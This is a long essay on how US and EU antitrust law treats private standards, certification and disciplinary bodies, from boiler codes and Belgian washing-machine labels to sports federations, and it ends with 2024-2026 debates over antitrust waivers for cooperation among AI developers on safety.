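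In 2004 Congress extended the same approach to standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. According to the Act's findings in the U.S. Code (2022), federal agencies had replaced thousands of their own standards with private ones since 1995. Private bodies can be sued under the antitrust laws over the standards they write, while government bodies generally cannot. Congress acknowledged that the chance of a standards body being held liable was "remote" in most cases, but many had little money for lawyers, and Congress thought they might cut back their work. According to the Congressional Record (2004), the bill's sponsor, Representative Sensenbrenner, told the House, without giving a number, that "sometimes frivolous" suits were becoming more frequent and making it harder for standards bodies to obtain technical information.

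To qualify, an organisation must develop or coordinate voluntary consensus standards through a process with openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Congress's findings give a fuller idea of what this means:

- Everyone known to be affected gets notice and a chance to take part.
- No single group dominates.
- People can easily get essential information about proposed and final standards.
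- Participants substantially agree on every material point after considering all objections.
- Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal.

The Act covers writing standards, interpreting them and using them in conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product, process or service meets the standard. A qualifying boiler society would therefore be protected when it explained the word "opens" and when it ruled on Marsh's valve, but not if it fixed prices or divided up a market. A club of boiler makers that wrote its code in private would not be protected, even if it later judged the valve fairly.

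Courts automatically apply the rule of reason to these activities when a qualifying body carries them out. To avoid treble damages as well, the body has to send the government its name, its address and documents describing the activity within 90 days of starting. For work already under way, the 90 days ran from 22 June 2004, the day the Act became law. The Justice Department (2004) announced the new procedure two days later. The American Concrete Institute filed its papers on 13 September, a week before the 90 days ended, according to the Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2004).

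The body then pays a successful plaintiff the actual loss, with interest and costs. If the body wins, it can also recover its own costs in some cases. Since courts already used the rule of reason for most disputes over standards, the lower damages probably help the body more than the promise that courts will apply that rule.

### Why the companies on the committee still face treble damages

The 2004 Act does not protect the companies that take part. Congress left them out of the definition of a standards body, and the damages section of the U.S. Code leaves unchanged the liability of anyone who takes part in the activity, is not a full-time employee of the standards body, and works in a business likely to benefit directly from the activity. This covers both a valve maker's engineer on the boiler committee and the engineer's employer.

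Congress gave no separate reason for excluding the companies, but it did find that standards bodies do not stand to benefit from antitrust violations in their committees. This suggests that it excluded the companies because they do stand to benefit. In the fuel cutoff case, Justice Powell had complained that ASME faced ruin for a fraud that helped someone else. If the 2004 Act had been in force and ASME had filed a notice, Hydrolevel could have recovered only its actual loss from ASME, while McDonnell & Miller would still have faced treble damages. Even so, ASME might have had trouble claiming the protection, because one man had written the "unofficial" reply without any of the balance or due process that the Act requires.

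Venable's *New Antitrust Protection for Standards Development Organizations* (2004), a note by an American law firm, reported criticism that the Act should also have protected participating members. The criticism was reasonable, since the experts on these committees mostly come from companies, and a company worried about treble damages may keep its engineers off them. But protecting the companies would have lowered the penalty for doing what McDonnell & Miller did. Anyone drafting an exemption for safety cooperation among AI developers also has to decide whether to protect the participating companies, and the decision is harder if those companies judge each other's conduct.

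### Dentists with the power of the state

These protections cover judgments about quality and safety. Industry bodies get much less leeway when they use a code of ethics to limit how their members compete for customers. The FTC challenged the California dentists' advertising rules and the skating coaches' ban on soliciting, and Congress excluded disputes over fees and advertising from the 1986 Act. Unlike the California dentists, the North Carolina dentists had a state board with legal authority over their profession.

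The board ran the state's licensing system for dentists. Faegre Drinker (2015), another law firm, lists its members as six dentists, a dental hygienist and a consumer. Other dentists elected the dentist members. Teeth whitening had become a good source of income for dentists, but people without dental licences began to offer it for less in shopping malls and elsewhere. SCOTUSblog recounts that dentists complained about the low prices. The board sent threatening letters to the cheaper providers and encouraged mall operators to evict their kiosks. Horty Springer's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam’rs v. F.T.C. (Summary)* notes that eight of ten board members had offered whitening at some time.

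The FTC took action against the board, and the board claimed state-action immunity. It had a better argument than the doctors in Astoria, who were private citizens on a hospital committee, because North Carolina had created the board and granted its powers. The FTC rejected the claim and found that the board had unreasonably restrained trade. The Fourth Circuit upheld the FTC's decision.

In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court affirmed the decision against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it, and no official outside the board had supervised the board's letters. *Supreme Court says ‘open wide’ to North Carolina teeth-whitening business* (Doyle, 2015) quoted Justice Kennedy's view that such people cannot regulate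 their own markets "free from antitrust accountability".

The board's official status therefore did not protect it, because the Court looked at who controlled the board and who checked its decisions. The Court did not have to find that the dentists were acting in bad faith, because its concern was that people who earn their living in a market may have mixed loyalties without noticing.

A state can still protect competitors who judge one another, but it has to supervise their decisions. Under *Patrick*, an official with no stake in teeth whitening would have needed the power to read the board's letters and withdraw any that did not serve the state's policy, and would have had to use that power. Only states can confer state-action immunity. If Congress wanted competitors to police an industry nationwide, it would need to exempt them by statute. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the limited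 allowance that the Supreme Court made for the New York Stock Exchange in *Silver*.

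## 1983–2026: EU law on associations that certify, discipline and ban

In the American gas burner case, Radiant claimed that utilities refused to supply gas to burners without their association's seal. Belgian water companies took part in a similar scheme for washing machines and dishwashers from 1979. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the scheme in 1983, under what was then Article 85 and is now Article 101. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had evidence of what the trade associations told one another before they signed the agreement, so the Court did not have to work from allegations as the American judges did.

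### A label for washing machines

Dirty water from a badly designed washing machine can flow back into the drinking-water pipes. Belgian law therefore allowed people to connect only machines with a device that prevents this, and made the water suppliers responsible for enforcing the rule. At first, the suppliers inspected machines by taking them apart in customers' homes. Later their national association, ANSEAU, approved models in advance and published lists of them. In December 1978 it agreed with manufacturers and official importers to replace the lists with a label. The companies would check their own machines and attach the label, and ANSEAU would check machines at random.

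According to the Court of Justice's *IAZ v Commission* (1983), only the CEG, a trade association whose members included makers and importers of the machines, could issue the labels. It gave them only to manufacturers and sole importers. This shut out parallel importers, who buy a brand's machines in another country and sell them outside the manufacturer's distribution network. Advertisements warned customers not to buy a machine without a label. Water companies in Brussels, Antwerp and Ghent checked machines in homes, and a household whose machine had no label had to supply a detailed plan of its plumbing and do any dismantling itself.

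At a meeting in October 1978, the CEG called the label a "weapon" against parallel imports. Three days later, it predicted that sales of unlabelled machines would drop even if they met ANSEAU's safety requirements.

ANSEAU and the manufacturer Miele answered that the agreement was meant to protect drinking water and make the checks cheaper, and that some of the companies did not want to restrict competition. The Court accepted that the agreement also served public health, but held that its purpose was still to restrict competition, even if some signatories had better motives. The companies that signed had about 90% of the market, so the Court readily found a restrictive effect as well.

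ANSEAU also argued that it could only make recommendations to the water companies. The Court replied that Article 101 covers a recommendation if enough members follow it to influence competition appreciably. The American eye doctors' association had won largely because its press release bound nobody. That argument protects a European association less, although ANSEAU had gone further than the eye doctors by advising its members to act on the label.

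The official importers had one fair complaint. Under the old lists, a parallel importer could benefit from an approval that somebody else had paid for. But ANSEAU could have charged every importer for labels, and after the Commission objected, it proposed a similar scheme. Outsiders would buy labels directly from ANSEAU for between 3.50 and 10 Belgian francs each and deposit a guarantee of 50,000 francs. The Commission told ANSEAU that such a scheme seemed capable of ending the restriction, though it had further objections that the final draft did not meet. The problem was who could get the label, and ANSEAU could have changed that without allowing unsafe machines into Belgium.

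### Cranes without a certificate

Dutch firms that rent out mobile cranes often rent them from one another. A crane can work only within about 50 kilometres of its base and customers book at very short notice, so a firm with a distant job may need a local competitor's crane. In 1985 crane firms and their customers set up a foundation, SCK, to certify firms that managed their business and maintained their cranes properly. From January 1991 SCK forbade certified firms to rent cranes from uncertified ones. Eleven firms complained to the Commission a year later, and the dispute led to *Stichting Certificatie Kraanverhuurbedrijf (SCK) and Federatie van Nederlandse Kraanbedrijven (FNK) v Commission* (1997), a judgment of the Court of First Instance, the lower of the EU's two courts.

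SCK's defence was reasonable. A customer who chooses a certified firm may not want to be sent a crane from an uncertified one. The Dutch authority that accredited SCK also required it to make sure that subcontractors met its conditions.

The Commission had said that such a ban might fall outside Article 101 if the certification system was open, independent and transparent, and accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems. It found that SCK failed on openness and equivalence, and the Court of First Instance agreed that both criteria mattered.

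The Court required openness because a ban on dealing with uncertified firms does most harm to firms that can't easily get a certificate. SCK said that anyone could join, and it had certified 12 firms that did not belong to the crane firms' trade association, FNK. But until 1992 certification cost FNK's members about a third of what it cost others, and only firms established in the Netherlands could join FNK. Until October 1993, foreign firms that wanted a certificate would also have had to trade on FNK's standard terms, which they had not helped draft.

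Equivalence tested whether the ban was about quality. If an uncertified crane comes with an equally good assurance of safety, banning certified firms from renting it does not improve quality and only protects those firms from a competitor. SCK did not recognise inspections by public authorities. The Commission also objected that a certified firm could not use an uncertified crane even if it could show that the crane met all SCK's requirements, or if the customer had expressly agreed.

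SCK argued that the ban was necessary to keep its system coherent. The Court rejected this argument because the system was itself unlawful as long as it was closed and did not accept equivalents. SCK's certified firms had about 37% of the Dutch market, enough for the restriction to matter. The Court also quoted minutes from 1983 of FNK members discussing whether to set up SCK, in which one member called the idea "a very healthy thing" that should have an effect on prices.

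SCK then asked for an exemption under what is now Article 101(3), arguing that it monitored safety more actively than the state did. The Court thought that enforcing the law was in principle a job for public authorities unless they chose to hand it to a private body, which the Dutch authorities had not done. SCK had also operated for more than five years without the ban, and its lawyer admitted that no customer had complained about uncertified cranes in that time. This admission damaged SCK's case because it suggested that customers had not noticed the problem the ban was meant to solve.

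If the boiler society in the earlier example operated in the Netherlands, Marsh would therefore have two good arguments against a ban on uncertified valves. It could show that valve makers outside the society paid more or waited longer for a certificate, or it could produce an independent laboratory's report and ask why the society would not accept it.

### Two lawyers and the *Wouters* test

The crane firms and the Belgian importers could not rely on their public purpose to avoid Article 101, but a professional body did so successfully in 2002. Two Dutch lawyers, Wouters and Savelbergh, wanted to form partnerships with the accountancy firms Arthur Andersen and Price Waterhouse. According to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Judgment in Case C-309/99* (2002), the Netherlands Bar refused to allow this under its own 1993 regulation. The Bar allowed lawyers to form partnerships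 with notaries, tax consultants and patent agents, but not with accountants.

The lawyers had some reason to be suspicious. In the full judgment, reproduced by Lexploria, they claimed that the Bar had tightened its rules in 1991, when it first received a request for a partnership with an accountant. The then head of the Bar had compared such a partnership to a marriage between a mouse and an elephant, which seems to express more concern about size than about ethics.

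The Bar argued that it was not an association of undertakings because Dutch law had created it to serve the public. The Court disagreed, because lawyers alone elected the Bar's governing bodies and the law only required it to act in the interest of the proper practice of the profession. If the state had defined the public-interest criteria and kept the final decision for itself, the rules would have been the state's and outside Article 101. The American rule for the North Carolina dentists similarly depends on whether the state actually controls what a profession does in the state's name.

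The Court of Justice found that the ban restricted competition because it denied clients a single firm for legal and accounting advice. The Court then considered what the Bar was trying to achieve and whether the harm to competition was inherent in achieving it, whereas an American court would have looked for benefits to competition. Lawyers must keep their clients' secrets and act only for them. Accountants certify accounts so that outsiders can trust them, and in the Netherlands they had no comparable duty of secrecy. A lawyer in a firm with accountants might be unable to fulfil both duties properly. The Court held that the ban did not infringe the treaty because the Bar "could reasonably have considered" it necessary.

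The Court gave the Bar considerable latitude. Some member states let lawyers and accountants work together, but the Court did not ask whether clients there had suffered. It said only that other countries' rules did not make the Dutch ones unlawful. It had also found that less extreme measures could have kept the legal market competitive, but accepted that the Bar could see no milder way to protect lawyers' independence and professional secrecy.

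### Two swimmers and a limit on nandrolone

Four years after the Bar case, which concerned a refusal of permission, the European Court of Justice applied the same test to a punishment in *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006). David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen were professional long-distance swimmers who came first and second in a World Cup race in Brazil in January 1999. Both tested positive for nandrolone, a steroid. The body produces a little of it naturally, so the rules treated it as doping only above 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Meca-Medina had 9.7 and Majcen 3.9.

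Swimming's international federation suspended the swimmers for four years. Experiments in January 2000 showed that people who eat certain foods, such as boar meat, can exceed the limit innocently. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, reconsidered the case and reduced the suspensions to two years. The swimmers then complained to the Commission that the limit had no sound scientific basis and that CAS was not independent enough of the International Olympic Committee. The Commission rejected the complaint.

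The Court of Justice rejected the lower court's view that anti-doping rules concerned only sport and so fell outside competition law. A professional athlete who is banned from races cannot earn a living from them, and an unjustified ban wrongly removes a competitor. The Court held that penalties are in principle inherent in an anti-doping system, since the rules could not be enforced without them, but that they must be limited to what is necessary for the proper conduct of the sport. The rules could be excessive in how they defined doping or in how severely they punished it.

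The swimmers still lost. In the studies published by 1999, the average natural level was one-twentieth of the limit, and the highest was nearly a third below it. An expert had warned about boar meat, but most scientists had not yet confirmed the risk. The Court did not decide whether a suspension of two or four years was too long, because the swimmers had not argued that it was. An association can therefore expect a court to review the length of a suspension, but *Meca-Medina* gives little guidance on what length would be excessive.

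After *Meca-Medina*, a court applying the *Wouters* test proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It checks that an association of undertakings has made a decision that restricts competition.
2. It examines the context and the aim. The aim must be a legitimate one, such as fair sport or independent legal advice, and protecting members' income does not count.
3. It considers whether the harm to competition is inherent in pursuing that aim.
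4. It asks whether the harm is proportionate. For a disciplinary rule, this covers both the definition of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

A rule that passes the test falls outside the prohibition in Article 101(1), so the association does not need the exemption in Article 101(3), which requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The test is therefore useful to a body whose rule protects people other than its members' customers.

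### Accountants who approved their competitors' courses

According to the Competition Bulletin (2013), it had been unclear whether *Wouters* was "a new beginning or an evolutionary dead-end". The Court resolved this by applying *Wouters* to Portugal's chartered accountants, this time ruling against the association.

Every chartered accountant in Portugal had to belong to the Order of Chartered Accountants (OTOC) and earn an average of 35 training credits a year. Twelve of those credits had to come from short courses that only the OTOC could teach. Accountants could earn the rest from other providers, but the OTOC decided which providers and courses to approve, and charged a fee for considering them. Its own courses needed no approval. The Portuguese competition authority fined the OTOC in 2010.

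The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-1/12 Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas* (2013) criticises how the OTOC, Portugal's professional body for accountants, approved rival training providers. Its conditions for approval were vague and nobody could review its decisions, so it could favour its own courses. Providers also had to apply at least three months before a course began, so they could not react quickly when a tax law changed. The Court accepted that training could improve accountants' work, but thought these restrictions appeared to go further than that aim required. It left the final assessment of the market to the Portuguese court.

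The danger was that the OTOC could turn down a good course out of self-interest without anyone being able to tell. The Court did not need evidence that it had done so. The same danger would be a serious problem for a boiler society that sold its own valves or testing services.

### The limits of December 2023

Sports federations often organise competitions and also decide whether others may do so. On 21 December 2023 the Court ruled on the conduct of two of them. The International Skating Union (ISU) required organisers of speed skating events to get its approval, and punished skaters who took part in unapproved events. Two Dutch speed skaters, Mark Tuitert and Niels Kerstholt, had complained to the Commission about penalties of up to a lifetime ban. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2024) notes that the Commission found in 2017 that the ISU's rules restricted competition by object and by effect,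 but imposed no fine.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-124/21 P* (2023) confirmed that the International Skating Union's (ISU) rules on authorising competitions had the object of restricting competition. Agence Europe's *CJEU confirms illegality of International Skating Union’s rules on authorisation of competitions* reported that nothing in the rules guaranteed that the ISU would use its powers in a transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate way. The ISU had a financial interest in refusing to authorise rivals' competitions and had given itself almost complete freedom to do so.

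The other case began in April 2021, when twelve leading football clubs announced a European Super League to compete with the Champions League. FIFA and UEFA, the world and European football federations, threatened to bar the clubs and their players from their own competitions. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied much the same reasoning to the federations' rules on approving new competitions. Agence Europe's *Prior approval by FIFA and UEFA of interclub football competitions* reported that the Court found these rules contrary to competition law. FIFA and UEFA could still require prior approval, and even penalise those who ignored the requirement, if they wrote down suitable criteria and followed fair procedures. The Court did not decide that they had to approve the Super League.

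The Court also restricted the *Wouters* test in these judgments. An association can no longer use it to defend a by-object restriction, however good its aim, and can only try to prove the four conditions of the exemption. Whether a rule is classified as a by-object restriction therefore matters far more than it did in 2002. A federation that gives itself unlimited power to exclude competitors may now lose before a court considers whether it had a good reason for any particular exclusion.

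It is less clear which bodies may use the test. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* quotes the Court as referring to rules of an association "such as a professional association or a sporting association" that pursue "certain ethical or principled objectives". Associations of lawyers or swimmers easily fit that description. A society of boiler manufacturers could not be sure of qualifying, because its members are companies selling products, not professionals with duties to clients or courts. It might argue that "such as" allows for other kinds of association and that preventing explosions is a principled objective.

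### A footballer's compensation and an agent's fee

The Court soon applied the new limit in a case about Lassana Diarra, a French footballer whose contract Lokomotiv Moscow ended in 2014 after a dispute. A FIFA tribunal ordered him to pay the club €10.5 million. Under FIFA's rules, any club that signed him could become jointly liable for that sum. If a player broke a contract during its early years, FIFA also presumed that his new club had encouraged the breach, and could ban that club from registering players. The Belgian club Charleroi wanted Diarra but would sign him only if it could avoid these consequences.

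In *Diarra* (2024) the Court held that the transfer rules restricted competition by object, and compared them to an agreement among employers not to hire one another's staff. When it considered the separate EU rules on free movement of workers, the Court accepted that keeping teams stable during a season can be a legitimate aim. But that aim could not justify the transfer rules under the *Wouters* test. The Court also criticised the criteria for calculating compensation, some of which were vague or had little to do with the player's employment. A club that wanted to hire Diarra could not easily predict what it would cost, and that uncertainty was itself a deterrent.

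The judgment is a problem for any association that punishes its members for dealing with someone it has found in breach. FIFA had made hiring Diarra so risky that a sensible club might decide against it, even though FIFA had not ordered every club to boycott him. If the boiler society threatened to fine anyone who bought Marsh's valves, a European court would probably treat that much like an agreement not to buy them.

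German courts have also asked the Court about football's rules for players' agents, including FIFA's limit on their fees. Agents are not members of the federation that regulates them. In May 2025, Advocate General Emiliou advised the Court that the *Wouters* test could in principle cover rules that affect non-members, if the rules met its conditions. His opinions do not bind the Court.

### Who can review the tribunal

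The swimmers' suspension had gone to arbitration in Lausanne, where awards can be appealed only to the Swiss Federal Court. Switzerland is not in the EU, and its courts do not annul an award merely because it conflicts with EU competition law. An athlete could therefore lose a case under rules that infringed Article 101 without any judge applying that article.

The skating judgment also dealt with arbitration. The Court has no general objection to it, since it can give athletes a quick decision from people who understand the sport. But skaters had not freely chosen arbitration, because they had to accept the ISU's terms to compete. The Court held that the Commission had been entitled to conclude that the arbitration rules reinforced the infringement, because skaters had no access to a court that could properly apply EU competition law and refer questions to the Court of Justice.

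RFC Seraing, a small Belgian football club, sold an investment company a share of the money it might earn from transferring its players. FIFA, which forbids such deals, fined the club and temporarily banned it from registering players. The CAS and the Swiss Federal Court both ruled against the club, and Belgian courts then treated the CAS award as final.

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice held that the national courts should not have been bound by the arbitration award. When a federation imposes arbitration on people whose economic activity takes place in the EU, national courts must be able to examine in depth whether an award is consistent with the basic principles of EU law, which include its competition rules. They must also be able to remedy an infringement, for example by ordering it to stop or awarding damages. The Court did not hold that FIFA's ban on these investments was unlawful.

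An association can still set up its own appeal tribunal, and it would be wise to, because an appeal can correct a penalty that looks too harsh after new evidence appears, as the swimmers' case shows. But it cannot make the tribunal's decisions final by saying so in its by-laws. The American courts that struck down the dressmakers' tribunals objected to a private group judging and punishing at all. The Court of Justice accepts private tribunals more readily, as long as a public court can review their decisions.

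### What the Commission tells associations to do

The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, revised in 2023, explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation among competitors. They do not bind the Court, but an association's lawyer would probably start with them.

The Commission offers a safe harbour for standards, a set of conditions under which it normally sees no restriction of competition. All competitors affected by the standard must be able to take part in choosing it. The procedure must be transparent, compliance must be voluntary, and everyone must have access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful, but the Commission will examine its effects on competition. The risk of harm to competition rises considerably if members may make only products that comply with the standard.

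The Commission gives an example of a standard that restricts competition by object. A national association of manufacturers sets a standard, then pressures other companies not to market products that do not meet it. The boiler society would be doing much the same if it pressed wholesalers to drop Marsh's valves. Publishing the test results and letting the wholesalers decide would be safer.

The Commission warns against giving one body the exclusive right to test whether products meet a standard, though it accepts that a temporary monopoly may be justified, for example while a laboratory recovers large start-up costs. This warning is consistent with the crane case, where SCK would not accept anyone else's assurance. The Commission has a separate safe harbour for sustainability standards, which deal with matters such as pollution and working conditions. It allows companies to accept binding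 requirements, but they must remain free to set themselves higher ones, and companies that don't join must not be forced to comply.

The Commission also lets competitors share a database about suppliers that use sustainable or unsustainable methods, provided they do not have to buy from some suppliers or avoid others. The database can contain unfavourable information about a supplier, and many customers may leave that supplier after reading it, but the Commission's concern is whether they remain free to choose.

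Checking compliance is difficult without collecting information, some of which may be commercially sensitive. Boiler makers who inspect Marsh's factory could learn what its next valve will cost or when it will go on sale. The Commission regards an exchange of future prices or production plans among competitors as especially serious, and a single disclosure by one company can count as an exchange. Passing the information through their association does not protect competitors. They can reduce the risk by having an independent third party collect it and give members only aggregated results or a conclusion about compliance. A laboratory could tell the society that Marsh's valve opened too slowly without passing on the drawings.

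### How a fine reaches the members

In the washing machine case, the Commission fined ANSEAU 76,500 ECU (the ECU was the euro's predecessor), the same amount as the manufacturers that expected to benefit most. It fined the smallest companies 9,500 ECU. The Commission considered ANSEAU largely responsible, even though the association was a non-profit whose job was to serve the public.

Whether a body is an association can affect its maximum fine, as the crane case shows. The Commission can fine an infringer up to 10% of its turnover. The Court of First Instance held that for FNK this meant its members' combined turnover, because FNK could bind them and its influence on the market came from their size. According to the Commission, the members of FNK and the firms in SCK had a turnover of more than 200 million ECU. But the Court classified SCK as an undertaking that sold certificates, not as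 an association, so only its own turnover counted. SCK's turnover was about 288,750 ECU a year, less than its fine of 300,000 ECU, which the Court reduced to 100,000 ECU.

Under the present rules, in Regulation 1/2003, if an association's infringement relates to its members' activities, the maximum fine is 10% of the combined turnover of the members active on the affected market. A society with a budget of €2 million could in theory face a fine of €500 million if its members on that market were ten boiler makers with a turnover of €500 million each.

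If the society cannot pay, it must ask its members to contribute. If they do not pay in time, the Commission can demand the money from any company whose representatives sat on the body that took the decision. After that, it can demand the money from other members active on the market. A member does not have to pay if it shows that it did not carry out the decision and either did not know about it or actively distanced itself from it before the investigation began. No company has to pay more than 10% of its own turnover.

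A company therefore takes a risk when it lends an employee to an association's disciplinary committee. Companies face a similar risk under American law, because the 2004 Act on standards bodies leaves those on the bodies' committees exposed to treble damages. European victims can also sue, but they recover only their actual loss and interest. Lawsuits by the firms they rule against are a greater threat to American associations than to European ones, which have relatively more to fear from the Commission.

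### Can a public aim excuse harm to competition?

In *Professional Engineers* the US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competitive bidding made buildings unsafe. The Court of Justice faced a similar argument in *API* (2014), a case about Italian road haulage. A body that included many representatives of the haulage industry set minimum operating costs, and carriers could not charge less. Defenders of the minimums said that underpaid carriers would neglect safety. The Court was willing to consider this, but pointed out that limits on driving hours, compulsory rest breaks and equipment that records them protect road users more effectively and restrict competition less.

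The engineers' ban on bids would probably have failed in Europe too, though after a longer analysis. Since 2023, the judges might not even have considered the safety argument. In January 2024 the Court held that minimum fees set by Bulgaria's bar council restricted competition by object, so the *Wouters* test was not available. A rule that stops clients from comparing engineers' prices would probably not fare much better.

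US and EU law differ more over rules that have little to do with price. The American golfers who suspended Jane Blalock could not defend themselves by proving that she had moved her ball. A European court would have accepted honest scoring as a legitimate aim and agreed that a tour needs penalties to protect it. It would then have asked whether the rules defined the offence clearly, whether a year's suspension was excessive, and why five of Blalock's competitors had judged her. The golfers might well have lost there too, but they could have tried again with clearer rules and a different panel.

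A safety body that passes the *Wouters* test has an advantage over its American counterpart, because it does not have to present accident prevention as a benefit to competition. A body that cannot rely on the test can still seek an exemption under Article 101(3), but it must prove all four conditions. SCK failed the first condition, which requires an improvement in the service, because it could not show that its certificate made cranes much safer than the law already did.

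## 2024–2026: The dispute over antitrust and AI safety cooperation

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the US counterpart to the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, which had been in place since 2000, without replacing it. AI developers were still working out what they could safely tell one another about the dangers of their models. By the autumn of 2026 they were arguing publicly about whether they needed an antitrust waiver, and four of them faced a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

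### What the agencies withdrew

Under the main safe harbour in the 2000 guidelines, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful, without studying it closely, if its participants together had no more than 20% of each market it might affect. The safe harbour excluded agreements that were illegal per se, agreements that the agencies would challenge without a detailed market study, and collaborations that amounted to mergers. A separate safe harbour protected joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it.

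In 2024 the agencies said that the guidelines risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, thinks the agencies misunderstood what safe harbours did. In its view, safe harbours let companies know which collaborations the agencies were unlikely to pursue, without granting immunity or changing the law.

Two FTC commissioners objected to the withdrawal. Melissa Holyoak wrote in dissent that it would leave businesses "grasping in the dark". Andrew Ferguson argued that the public needs guidance on how the Commission will enforce the law, so that businesses can plan.

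The leading AI developers probably lost less than most companies did. The Forum's members almost certainly have more than 20% of any market for the most advanced models, and the safe harbour would not have covered an agreement to pause if the agencies considered it illegal per se. But the guidelines also explained how the agencies would assess collaborations outside the safe harbours. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in favour of new legislation, concedes that the guidelines were generic but says they gave companies some reassurance.

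In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry, docket ATR-2026-0001, into new guidance on collaborations among competitors. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said that businesses needed "transparency and predictability from enforcers more than ever". ICLE asked the agencies to restore the 20% safe harbour and add one of 25% for joint research, the figure the EU uses. It also asked them to confirm that courts should apply the rule of reason to safety standards set through an open and non-discriminatory process. Several other groups, including RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, asked for guidance specifically on AI security.

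ICLE argues that the withdrawal did most of its harm by discouraging collaborations that then never happened. That is plausible but hard to check. One of its examples is a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models they had already released. Antitrust worries may have kept unreleased models out, but a company has other good reasons not to show its next product to its closest competitor.

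The agencies do not seem to have published new guidelines yet. They had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security's article appeared in the summer of 2026, and in mid-November antitrust experts were still saying they would like some.

### A bill to protect sharing and delays

Some members of Congress preferred to change the law. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with one representative from each party. It would give AI developers a defence against antitrust claims when they work together on six kinds of risk:

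- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing AI or turning it into a weapon, in a way that seriously threatens national security. This includes distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.
- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- Certain serious dangers to critical infrastructure.
- A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or turn it off.
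- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers.
- Weak protection against unauthorised access, if it creates one of these dangers or one of the four countries is behind the access.

The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had been reluctant to warn one another about hackers because their lawyers said exchanging information with competitors might be illegal. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing. Some companies were still uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress provided that companies do not violate the antitrust laws by sharing certain information about cyber threats or helping one another deal with them.

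According to Just Security, the 2015 law may have changed little about what companies were allowed to do, and mainly made them more certain of it. The new bill would do the same for information about AI risks, but it would also protect companies that coordinate a delay in developing or releasing a model. Such a delay is an output restriction, and Just Security accepts that it could be illegal per se today. The bill therefore goes well beyond the 2015 law it is modelled on, because it might legalise something that courts would now condemn.

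Just Security uses distillation to explain why companies might need to delay releases together. A developer can release a powerful model only to trusted partners at first, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to copy the model through distillation. But if a competitor puts a similar model on general sale the same week, the Chinese company can copy that one, and the first developer has lost customers for nothing. Government testing creates a similar problem. A recent executive order calls for developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release. A developer that thinks 90 days would be wiser may not want to wait alone.

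A company that relied on the bill would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to address a covered risk. It would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned from competitors, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before taking part in a coordinated delay. The Department could still ask a court to stop conduct that broke the antitrust laws. A court could stop even a company that had acted in good faith if its conduct was likely to make the danger worse.

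These conditions make the bill harder to abuse, but they also give companies less assurance. Competitors could still sue, and a company would have to prove its motives in court. The "exclusive purpose" test is hard to meet for a company that would also welcome a few more months to finish its own model. Justice White worried in *Allied Tube* that an honest company might have to pay for a trial to clear itself, and that concern applies here too.

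The Just Security article comes from people with a stake in the bill. They developed a legislative proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute in 2025, and the Institute later advised the sponsors' offices and endorsed the bill. The article also lists the Institute among the groups that asked the agencies for guidance. The writers are open about these ties, which don't make their legal analysis wrong. But their claim that antitrust fears are "a central factor" in keeping developers from cooperating rests partly on off-the-record remarks by the developers' employees and on the companies' own statements to the government.

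The bill, S. 5105 in the Senate, does not appear to have become law. On 15 September John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said passing any AI legislation in the near term would be difficult.

### Amodei asks for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI developers to slow down together and put more work into safety. He expected antitrust law to be an obstacle, and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions "or at least" enabled them. Officials would not have to attend, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

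OpenAI disagreed with Amodei about the waiver. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of a federal framework for safety but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation". On 15 September its head of policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Lehane did not expect to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines may share sensitive information about safety, and that the government had already cleared companies to share information about cyber threats.

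Both of Lehane's examples involve companies telling one another about dangers. An airline that warns its competitors about a faulty part has not agreed with them to fly less. His examples therefore support joint work on testing or security much better than a common limit on how fast models improve. Amodei's request is similarly ambiguous. His proposed waiver for "conversations" is broader than it sounds, because the conversations he had in mind were partly about slowing down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

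### Four subscribers sue

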